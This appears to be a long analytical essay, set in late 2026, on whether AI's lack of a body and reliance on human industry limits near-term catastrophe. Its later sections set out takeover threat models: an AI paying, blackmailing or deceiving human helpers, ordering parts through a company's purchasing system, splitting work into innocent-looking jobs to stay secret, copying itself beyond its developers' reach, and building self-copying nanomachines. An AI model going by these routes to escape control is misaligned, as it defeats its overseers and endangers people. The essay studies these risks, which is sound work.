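# Do the lack of a body and dependence on human industry limit near-term catastrophic risk from AI?

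## What the question is and why the answer depends on the kind of catastrophe

The most capable AI systems are programs that run on specialised chips in large data centres. People build those data centres, make the chips, generate the electricity and repair what breaks. The programs control very few machines that can act on the physical world. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether these facts limit the harm AI could do in the next decade or so.

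Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI agents already surpass human experts on one-shot tasks but lag on long, open-ended projects. Suppose a fuse blows in the rack of chips running such an agent. The agent can diagnose the fault, order the part and write the instructions, but a person has to replace the fuse. One observer might conclude that a system that needs technicians would not succeed in a conflict with them, while another might respond that a technician would probably replace the fuse anyway as a routine work order.

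The physical bound is the claim that AI's lack of a body and of control over industry limits how bad a near-term catastrophe can be, or delays it. The claim is intuitively appealing. The Economist, in *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, notes that language models may have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859, while robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet. It adds that this contrast has comforted people who fear AI's effects.

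### No body, and no factories

The claim conflates two things an AI might lack, embodiment and actuation. Embodiment means having a machine body, such as a robot, vehicle or drone, through which a system acts on the physical world. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses "embodied AI" in much the same sense, for AI in robots or other systems. Actuation is broader and means turning a decision into physical movement or change, whether a machine or a person does it. A program without a body therefore has actuation when, for example, an electrician acts on an email it sent.

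An AI system without a body can still have many ways to act on the physical world. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by this ability. The system he describes has no physical embodiment but can order materials, direct experiments, give directions to people, and control existing robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. He acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may slow it down.

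The other shortage is in production, which depends on the industrial base, meaning the mines, power plants, factories, transport and skilled people that produce and maintain physical goods, including AI chips. Cotra traces the chain in Planned Obsolescence, from high-purity quartz from specialised mines, to silicon wafers made from the quartz, to lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, to the buildings that hold the chips and the power stations that run them. Bodies alone do not close this gap. A thousand capable robots could change many fuses, but they would still depend on somebody's factory for the fuses and for their own replacement motors. Farm machinery also depends on people. Farmers have vastly more of it than their ancestors had in the year 1000, but Cotra writes in a later issue of Planned Obsolescence that if no human could do any farm work, the combine harvesters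 would sit idle and output would fall by 100%.

"Industrial control" in this debate means control of production. Engineers use nearly the same phrase for the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids, waterworks and factories, also called operational technology. An intruder in a power station's computers may be able to stop the turbines, but would need far more capability to keep them running for ten years.

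### What "bound" can mean

The claim that physical dependence limits the risk could mean that certain outcomes stay out of reach for the whole period, however good the software gets. It could also mean that the worst outcomes remain possible but would come later, perhaps once factories have built enough robots. Or it could mean that the limit holds only while people make certain choices, such as keeping human crews in power stations or requiring a human signature on orders for dangerous materials.

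Suppose that AI cannot run a chip factory without people. If that limit is permanent, we can focus on other risks. If it is temporary, we need to know when it will end. The limit may also be conditional, lasting only as long as factory owners prefer staff to robots, which is a commercial decision. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that people could build an AI system with all the skills to sustain itself and never deploy it widely enough for that to happen. She doubts they would hold back, and expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the systems can do the work.

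Arguments about this question easily shift between different meanings of "limit". Most of the evidence for a physical limit describes present conditions, such as who staffs the mines and what robots can pick up. That evidence is equally consistent with a ceiling on the risk, a delay, or a limit that holds only under certain conditions, so choosing between them requires a further argument.

"Near-term" means roughly the next ten years, to about the end of 2036. The choice of window matters because a fifteen-year delay would rule out a catastrophe within that period, but a four-year delay would not.

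### Three outcomes that make different demands

In this debate, "catastrophe" covers both very many deaths and a lasting loss of human control. That category is too broad to reason about, because an AI system would need quite different things from the physical world to cause each kind.

A mass-casualty event kills very many people but leaves the survivors in charge of their own affairs. It does not require an AI that acts against its developers. Amodei lists misuse for destruction as a separate risk, in which a terrorist gets help from a system that follows instructions. Neither the terrorist nor the system needs to keep chip factories running afterward.

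Takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power over human affairs against people's will, whether or not people survive. The worry usually concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines both terms more narrowly. The AI must go egregiously against its developer's intentions, with no other human group controlling it, and it must seize effectively all power by some means other than deals with people that it largely honours. A dictator who conquers a country with obedient AI does not meet either definition of takeover, because a person ends up with the power. Takeover also does not require vastly superhuman AI. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argued that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

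In one form of AI takeover, people survive and still staff the mines and power stations, but they no longer decide what these are used for. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly keep robust control of the world while depending on humans for key physical tasks.

Extinction with the AI surviving requires far more. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans. The word "almost" matters a good deal for the physical bound, because a few thousand survivors could still be forced to do repairs. If nobody is left, machines have to do every job. That requires what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died.

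Sceptics and worriers often have different outcomes in mind. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI could not easily cause human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had already taken control would not need to hurry and could kill people off at any later date. If that is right, an obstacle to sudden extinction offers little protection against a takeover that comes first. Any estimate of how often takeover would lead to extinction is guesswork. Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at around 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of all living people, but labels the exercise speculative. The estimates are still useful because Redwood takes the risk of takeover seriously, yet expects some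 people to survive in about three in four takeovers.

The lack of its own industrial base is a direct obstacle to an AI causing human extinction and surviving it. It does little to prevent a mass-casualty event, which depends on whether a person or a machine can carry out a handful of physical steps. A takeover that leaves people alive depends largely on whether they would keep working for a system that had power over them.

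### What AI can do at the end of 2026

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human tester needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original plot. The November update, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models' judgment lags behind. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

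Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do. He cites data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than it does on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks completed with 80% reliability also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. These data are a fair warning against treating benchmark hours as working hours, but they do not show that progress has stalled. A separate METR study of Anthropic, summarised by The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control of the work.

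AI is further along in attacking and defending computer systems. OpenAI released two models in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It judged that both reach its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The same models struggle with some physical tasks when they control a body. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. In 90 attempts at loading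 a dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, with 61 successes in 100 trials. The models had persistent trouble with grasping. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, notes that every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved squeezing it between the robot's palms. Changing a fuse is probably more like loading a dishwasher than walking across a room.

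The test was a simulation using general language models, so it may understate what a purpose-built robot system can do. Some of the weakness lies in the software between model and machine. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which real robot arms stood bottles upright. Better control tools raised Astra's success from five attempts in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, without a change of model. But physical robots show the same pattern. One ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at this year's humanoid games in Beijing, faster than the human world record, but *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that no robot can reliably take a load of laundry from basket to ironing. *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (Hindustan Times) reports that the best robot hands now match human ones for dexterity but fall well short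 in touch, and that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

### Three positions

Some people think that physical dependence limits the harm AI can do, or delays it for decades. The most useful estimate for this view comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, his median estimate was that AI would be able to sustain itself without people in fifty years. Others think that people and software can already do the things AI would otherwise need a body to do. Amodei calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to an AI takeover, but thinks it fails for roughly this reason. Cotra takes a third view, that the limit is real but will more likely than not be gone within ten years.

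These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lee and Cotra disagree about when AI could do without people, which matters most for extinction. Amodei's answer concerns takeover, which may not require AI to do without people. In the debate with Cotra, Lee accepts that an AI model could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

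## The case that physical dependence limits the risk

Lee's median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is fifty years from now, but his range is wide. In his debate with Cotra, he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never arriving at 10 to 20%. That leaves more than 40% for between twenty and fifty years from now, and 30 to 40% for later. So even Lee thinks AI will probably be able to do without people one day. He has doubted machine rule since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* reported five reasons he had given in Vox for not fearing it.

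If the forecast is right, an AI that killed everyone before 2037 would almost certainly destroy itself too. Whether physical dependence limits anything else depends on the arguments behind the forecast and on related arguments, some from people who do not share Lee's conclusions.

### Working machines spread slowly

Lee, who has reported on robotics and self-driving cars for years, says "these things always take longer than you think they will". Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but the robots are still not everywhere. His other example is the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very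 hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. The software now basically works, but Lee still expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and win approval from regulators before most taxis are driverless.

Lee argues from these cases that machines for physical work take many years to go from a working prototype to widespread use, even when no further breakthrough is needed. He adds that a self-sufficient AI would need robots for every physical job that people now do, and that today's robots are not yet adequate prototypes, mainly because of their hands and durability. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. If he is right, even a perfect prototype unveiled tomorrow would not be built in sufficient numbers in the near term.

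Lee also argues that for most factory tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid robot, if a person carries the box of parts over to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then scale up. Production could grow enormously this way and still need human workers. A boom in robotics might therefore look like the end of AI's dependence on people when it has only raised output per person.

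Lee's comparison with birds comes closest to an argument for a permanent limit. Aeroplanes are in some respects far more sophisticated than birds, but nobody knows how to build something with a bird's energy efficiency that can also land on a branch. The human body might be similarly hard to match, since a cut finger heals and no factory makes a motor that does. But Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a solution, perhaps after decades of work on a different kind of technology.

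The argument therefore supports a delay, but the length is uncertain because the evidence comes from a few cases. Lee says he doesn't know exactly why Starship did not grow faster, and one of his guesses is that the business was not very profitable. Low profits on lunch deliveries are weak evidence of how fast companies would automate a chip factory. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems are capable enough. Waymo is better evidence for Lee than Starship is, since its backers had plenty of money and saw a large market, and it still took a very long time.

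Slow deployment of robots matters most for scenarios in which AI causes human extinction and survives it. It does not protect against a mass-casualty event that needs no fleet of robots. It helps prevent takeover only if AI cannot rely on people to do physical work, like Lee's workers with cameras and earpieces. Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Fast progress in robotics with very few humanoids would suggest to him that people will remain essential.

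### What the textbooks leave out

Even if enough robots existed, they would still have to know how to do the work, and much of that knowledge is tacit, which means people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Lee illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears overnight, while the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

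The thought experiment is strong because the rest of humanity might still be stuck for decades even with billions of pairs of good hands, plenty of clever engineers and a complete set of equipment. Robots with the same textbooks could be stuck too, however intelligent their software. But the estimate of decades is an untested intuition, and Lee says he does not know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view of how much its factories would gain from automation.

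Cotra has two replies. The first is that AI companies and chipmakers will already have trained AI systems on these tasks, because automating a skilled worker's job is profitable. They will have used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. The workers in Lee's story vanish before anyone has learned from them, whereas Cotra expects AI systems to have been learning the workers' jobs for years before having to do without them. Her second reply is that AI systems may become much better at learning in general. They would then approach an unfamiliar task by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

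Lee questioned whether the first reply gets the incentives right, since automating a chip factory without speeding it up would save only a few thousand salaries, a small sum in that industry. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate for the magazine Asterisk, pointed out that efforts to make chips in America keep running short of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, so the gain would come from building more factories. Lee then suggested that the main bottleneck might be the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge to America. This seems to support Cotra's case more than his, because if scarce know-how keeps a very profitable industry from expanding, companies have a strong reason to capture it. Lee agreed that people will be working on this.

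Collier asked about the thousands of components and materials that go into the process, many of them from suppliers further up the supply chain with less incentive to train an AI on their work. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from very broad training, and she expects physical skills to follow a similar path. That may happen, but such robots do not exist yet, and Lee's argument is strongest for these obscure suppliers.

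Lee appears to have made a related point in a comment under an earlier essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI. According to the comment, important information is scattered across an organisation, and if a stranger started asking employees weirdly specific questions, the company would probably tell them to stop answering. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could gather industrial know-how in secret, but it doesn't apply if a chipmaker trains an AI on its own production line with the staff's full knowledge.

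The argument from tacit knowledge also supports only a delay, since even in Lee's story people eventually restart the factories. But the delay could be fatal to an AI that had killed everyone, because its existing chips and power supplies could fail before it learned to make new chips. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait until it had the knowledge. If a takeover left people alive, engineers would still know the factory settings.

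### Experiments take time

Cotra's second reply depends on trial and error, and each trial in a chip factory uses real machines for as long as the process takes. This leads to a more general argument that intelligence cannot replace experiments. Amodei, who expects a great deal from AI, gives the most careful version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on its benefits. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is in short supply.

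Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists five things that could limit what it achieves. Physical processes take time, so even a very clever biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Human laws and habits slow things down. Finally, an AI cannot break the laws of physics.

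A little arithmetic shows how the first of these works. Suppose a project needs *k* experiments one after another, each lasting a time *d*, plus an amount of thinking that would take people a time *R*. If AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, the project takes

*T = kd + R/s*

A project that requires ten consecutive three-month experiments and five years of thinking would take people seven and a half years. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast, the top of the range Amodei assumes, would finish the thinking in about 18 days, but the project would still take a little over two and a half years. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about 16 days.

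To do better than that, the AI has to reduce the number of experiments in sequence or the time each takes. Amodei thinks it often could. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or notice things that people have overlooked. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. Many discoveries of this importance do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. In his view, constraints limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time as it is used to get around them, although some never go away.

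Lee draws a stronger conclusion, that if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligent AI will have to run experiments on them like everybody else. His review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, disputes their guess that such an AI could "crack the secrets of DNA" in less than a week and go on to design living things for its own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers grow AI models through training and cannot predict the details of what they will get. Lee agrees, and thinks living organisms, wars and elections must be similarly unpredictable.

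Readers of Understanding AI objected to an earlier version of this argument. Lee apparently replied to one of them that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it, because simulations rely on simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check, and because a supplier might send a part that does not match its specification. The reader answered that engineers simulate a new skyscraper design and get it right the first time, without first building several that collapse.

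I think both sides are partly right. Skyscrapers stand up the first time because engineers have long experience of how steel and concrete behave, and old tests can replace new ones when a design resembles something people have already built. Experiments are therefore most needed for technologies with no close precedent, such as the microscopic self-replicating machines that Cotra mentions as a possible alternative to robots. The same reader also made a point that is harder to answer, that a hostile AI could still run tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it.

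The length of the delay will vary by field, and its minimum is hard to estimate. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. The laws of physics are an absolute limit, but no catastrophe discussed here requires breaking them. Whether the aim is mass killing, takeover or extinction, the need for experiments protects us from plans that rely on new inventions, but much less from plans that use weapons, machines and methods that already work.

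Amodei does not think these limits make AI safe. In his later essay on risk, he repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word and says that this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation. Lee's review quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go "really really badly", a figure that covers more than takeover. This is consistent with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about how quickly AI could do good. Some of the delays it describes come from clinical trials, legal requirements and the wish not to harm anyone. Amodei notes in passing that an aligned AI would respect these constraints but an unaligned one might not. A hostile AI would face other difficulties, above all the need for secrecy, but we cannot assume that the timetable for curing cancer applies to an attack.

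### Capability and power

The arguments so far concern how long things take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object instead that people who worry about superintelligence conflate capability with power. Capability is roughly what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is how far it can change the world around it. The paper attributes human power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. On this view, a more intelligent machine does not automatically become more powerful, because somebody has to give it the tools.

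The two computer scientists predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their means of control include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect there to be time to put these in place. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the slower stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. He notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering exam questions.

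Lee makes a historical version of the argument in Understanding AI. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman did, because governments controlled the resources that turned the scientists' ideas into weapons and intelligence. Lee writes that a rogue AI would begin with a massive material disadvantage compared with governments and large companies.

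He seems to have worked through what this would mean in practice in a comment under another Understanding AI essay, replying to Karnofsky's argument that AIs could develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. In his example, an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers tries to build a robot army. It would need a large factory, which would require a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would also have to recruit skilled workers, some of whom would figure out what they were making and report it. It could move to a deserted Pacific island, but it would have to build ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make many small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

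This account is persuasive about why it would be hard to build an army from nothing. It is less persuasive about takeover in general, because an AI might gain control of existing factories and weapons. Lee accepts this, and finds it "totally plausible" that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. He proposes that we not give AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure, but concedes that we may lack the foresight and discipline to follow through.

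The wartime scientists are also an imperfect comparison. Fermi and Turing were not trying to seize power from the Allied leaders, so their failure to gain it is weak evidence of what a determined group could have done. There were few of them, whereas Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that can work together. The leaders also had many other advisers. Lee expects people to still have other sources of advice, since they could ask a rival company's AI for help, so a rogue system would have to outsmart humans advised by the second-best AI.

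That defence works only if some of the other AI systems are trustworthy. Earlier in the same review, Lee agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers will not be able to design AI models that predictably follow human instructions. He thinks people could still make copies with different goals, some of which would be willing to help. He may be right, but if every company trains its models in much the same way, they may well share the same failures, so the second-best AI would be poor protection against the best one.

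Of these arguments, the distinction between capability and power bears most directly on takeover, including one that leaves everyone alive. Greater intelligence alone could never overcome this limit, so it could in principle hold forever, but only as long as people withhold the tools that would give AI power. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that they mostly will. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow where safety matters but argues that the paper understates how much AI will change. One of Lee's readers in Understanding AI objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would mean giving up a great deal of economic growth, which is a reason to expect pressure against any such rule.

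The distinction does much less to prevent a mass-casualty event through misuse, where the AI needs no power of its own.

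## The case that people and software can already supply the hands

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of the tools that would turn an AI's capability into power. The opposing view is that a capable AI could get hold of enough tools anyway, because it could operate existing machines and many people will do physical work for someone they know only online.

### Amodei's reply

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks what a government should fear if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027. Its people would think ten times as fast as we do. Amodei thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world, by force or by influence, if it chose to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists the scenario among the essay's warnings as "AI with nation-state power".

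Amodei responds to the objection that the country's citizens would have no bodies by arguing that the AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars. It could speed up robotics research or build its own fleet of robots. It could manipulate large numbers of people or pay them. Amodei also doubts that control requires a physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

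These replies differ in how soon they would apply. Self-driving cars are on the roads now, but they can't do manual work such as changing a fuse. A new fleet of robots could do much more, but it would face the delays Lee describes. Only people are already available in the billions, with skilled hands and the knowledge to run factories. Most of the argument therefore depends on the footnote, which Amodei does not develop. He moves on to whether an AI would want to take over, which he considers the key question.

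### Help from outside

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that can talk to users could pay, blackmail or trick them into helping it, or just ask. They compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users, many of its users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to recruit supporters. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

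The parade shows that people will go somewhere because of text a machine wrote, at least if the invitation looks ordinary. GPT-4o's supporters were more committed, but complaining to a company takes little effort. Neither group did anything difficult or dangerous, or kept working for months. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that both effects were accidental, and that a smarter AI could do far better if it were trying to influence people. That seems likely, but how much better is unclear.

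Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to use robots, and think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. The evidence is mixed. Better control software doubled the success rate of one pair of robot arms at standing bottles upright, but even the best robot hands still have a poor sense of touch. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies might put AI in charge of robot fleets, so it would not need to hack them, and that the longer AI takes to become dangerous, the more robots there will be. Slow progress in AI would therefore not necessarily make us safer. They also suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Whether so few would be enough depends on how much laboratory skill still limits what such assistants could do.

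### The remote-worker argument

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all rely on roughly the same reasoning:

1. People who act only at a distance get physical things done.
2. A sufficiently capable AI can do whatever a person acting at a distance can do.
3. Therefore a sufficiently capable AI can get physical things done.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. If they would worry us, he argues, so should a large population of AIs without bodies.

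The reasoning is valid, but "physical things" covers tasks of very different difficulty. People acting at a distance have had houses built and rivals murdered, but it doesn't follow that they could run a national power grid against the wishes of its engineers. An imprisoned crime boss can have someone killed on the other side of the country, but many such bosses never get themselves out of prison. He also typically built his organisation before his arrest, among people who had met him and knew what happened to those who disobeyed.

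One problem with the claim that AI can do whatever a remote person can do is that remote workers have a legal identity. They can open a bank account, sign a lease and show a passport if somebody asks. An AI is not a legal person, so it would have to act through a willing human, a company that a human had set up, or a false identity. With an account, it could earn money from online work or steal it. That might easily cover a courier's fee, but buying a factory would require far more money and attract far more questions.

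Trust and reputation are harder to speed up. A supplier dealing with a stranger will often accept only a small order at first, then wait for the payment to arrive before accepting a larger one. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person still has to wait for the supplier. Some dealings also require a meeting in person, such as an inspection of the premises or an interview for a sensitive job. The AI could hire somebody to attend, but that person would then know something about the plan.

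A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a plan needs *n* helpers, and that each has an independent chance *q* of giving it away. The chance that nobody does is

*P = (1 − q)ⁿ*

If *q* is 5%, a plan with five helpers stays secret 77% of the time, one with twenty helpers 36% of the time, and one with a hundred helpers less than 1% of the time. If *q* is only 0.1%, a plan with a hundred helpers stays secret about 90% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy depends a lot on whether the AI can divide the work into jobs that look innocent. A courier who delivers a sealed box has nothing to report, while the skilled workers in Lee's imaginary robot factory would see what they were building.

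The best answer to these difficulties is that an AI may not have to pose as a freelance stranger. A company that uses AI to run its purchasing lets the system spend from its bank account and order in its name from suppliers who already trust it. When the system orders a part, the order looks like any other, and a technician fits the part because it is on the day's list of jobs. The company's remaining permissions and checks would limit such an AI, but companies have a commercial reason to loosen these as the systems improve. The AI would still need to deceive the people doing the work about its purpose, but not about who employs them.

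AI also differs from a remote worker in ways that both raise and lower the risk. No employer has had a remote staff like the millions of fast-thinking copies that Amodei imagines. But AI systems run on machines that people own and maintain, so the operator of a data centre can read what a model writes and switch it off. Employers don't have this kind of control over a remote worker's brain, and the alien hackers in Karnofsky's comparison are on a planet we cannot reach. Operators would lose some of their control if an AI copied itself to computers that its developers did not know about.

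People and software that could act for an AI already exist, but it is much less clear that an AI capable of directing them does. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares are all describing systems more capable than the best people, while METR's tests suggest that current models' judgment still lags well behind their technical skill. A long campaign to recruit and manage people who might become suspicious would depend heavily on judgment.

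### Machines that would replace industry

An AI that depended on human workers could perhaps take over, but it could not kill everyone without losing its workforce. In the most ambitious version of the case, an AI could avoid this problem by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves from common materials. After the first few steps, it would no longer need workers, robots or existing factories.

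The idea is older than modern AI. The first chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) opens with a company research director's claim that protein engineering was the first major step towards structuring matter "atom by atom". His *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out what machines that could do this might look like. Drexler considered mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny tool would push each atom or molecule into place, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide. His calculations suggested that factories built this way could copy themselves every hour.

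In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of self-copying microscopic factories, largely by appeal to biology. Such factories are certainly possible, because algae already are factories of this kind. An alga is solar-powered and about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Ribosomes inside each cell follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins of almost any design.

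Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that life is far from the best that physics allows. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself, so it rarely finds a design that needs several new parts at once. It also builds mostly with proteins, which fold into shape under forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers do not have to work this way. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, designed an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design may not work. They propose that ribosomes could make the first tools, which would then make smaller and stronger ones.

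Michael Anissimov later suggested, as media director of the Singularity Institute, which promoted research on safe AI, that the most direct route to such factories might be a smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky made this central to an argument about extinction in *AGI ruin* (2022). He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable connection to the world would have little difficulty becoming powerful "independent of human infrastructure". In his example, an AI orders custom-made molecules over the internet, then persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The result is a primitive factory that builds better machines, which multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

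If this is possible, the physical bound does not hold even for extinction. The AI would need human hands only once, for an errand, so almost none of the limits in Lee's account would apply. It would not need a fleet of humanoid robots or skilled staff from Taiwan. The machines would still have to produce computer chips or a substitute, or the AI would stop running when its existing hardware wore out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such machines to be able to combine into larger structures such as power plants, so they presumably think the machines would make chips too.

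Yudkowsky calls his example a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as good. SSC Podcast (2025) makes the same point with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it cannot imagine a ladder or a helicopter. This is a fair warning against assuming that we have thought of everything. But the chimpanzee's ignorance of helicopters doesn't show how long they take to invent, and an example is a lower bound only if it would work, so it still matters whether Yudkowsky's would.

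### The trouble with diamond

The most detailed criticism is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase for the final machines in his example. The physicist found no scientific literature under that name, but did find an attempt to develop the underlying technology. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis. They planned to finish the first three of four steps by 2023 and to have working commercial factories by 2030, but they did not complete the first step.

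The physicist describes one of the collaboration's simulations, in which a tool lowers a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and pulls away, and the atoms are supposed to stay behind. At this scale the tool cannot grip by friction, as it could with a brick, so it has to bond with the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. In the simulation, the atoms failed to stay on the surface four times out of five when the tool's tip contained germanium, and every time when it contained silicon. A later paper reported that a better simulation with germanium worked every time, which the physicist finds unlikely. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would tend to fuse if they met, a serious problem for a factory that needs vast numbers of them.

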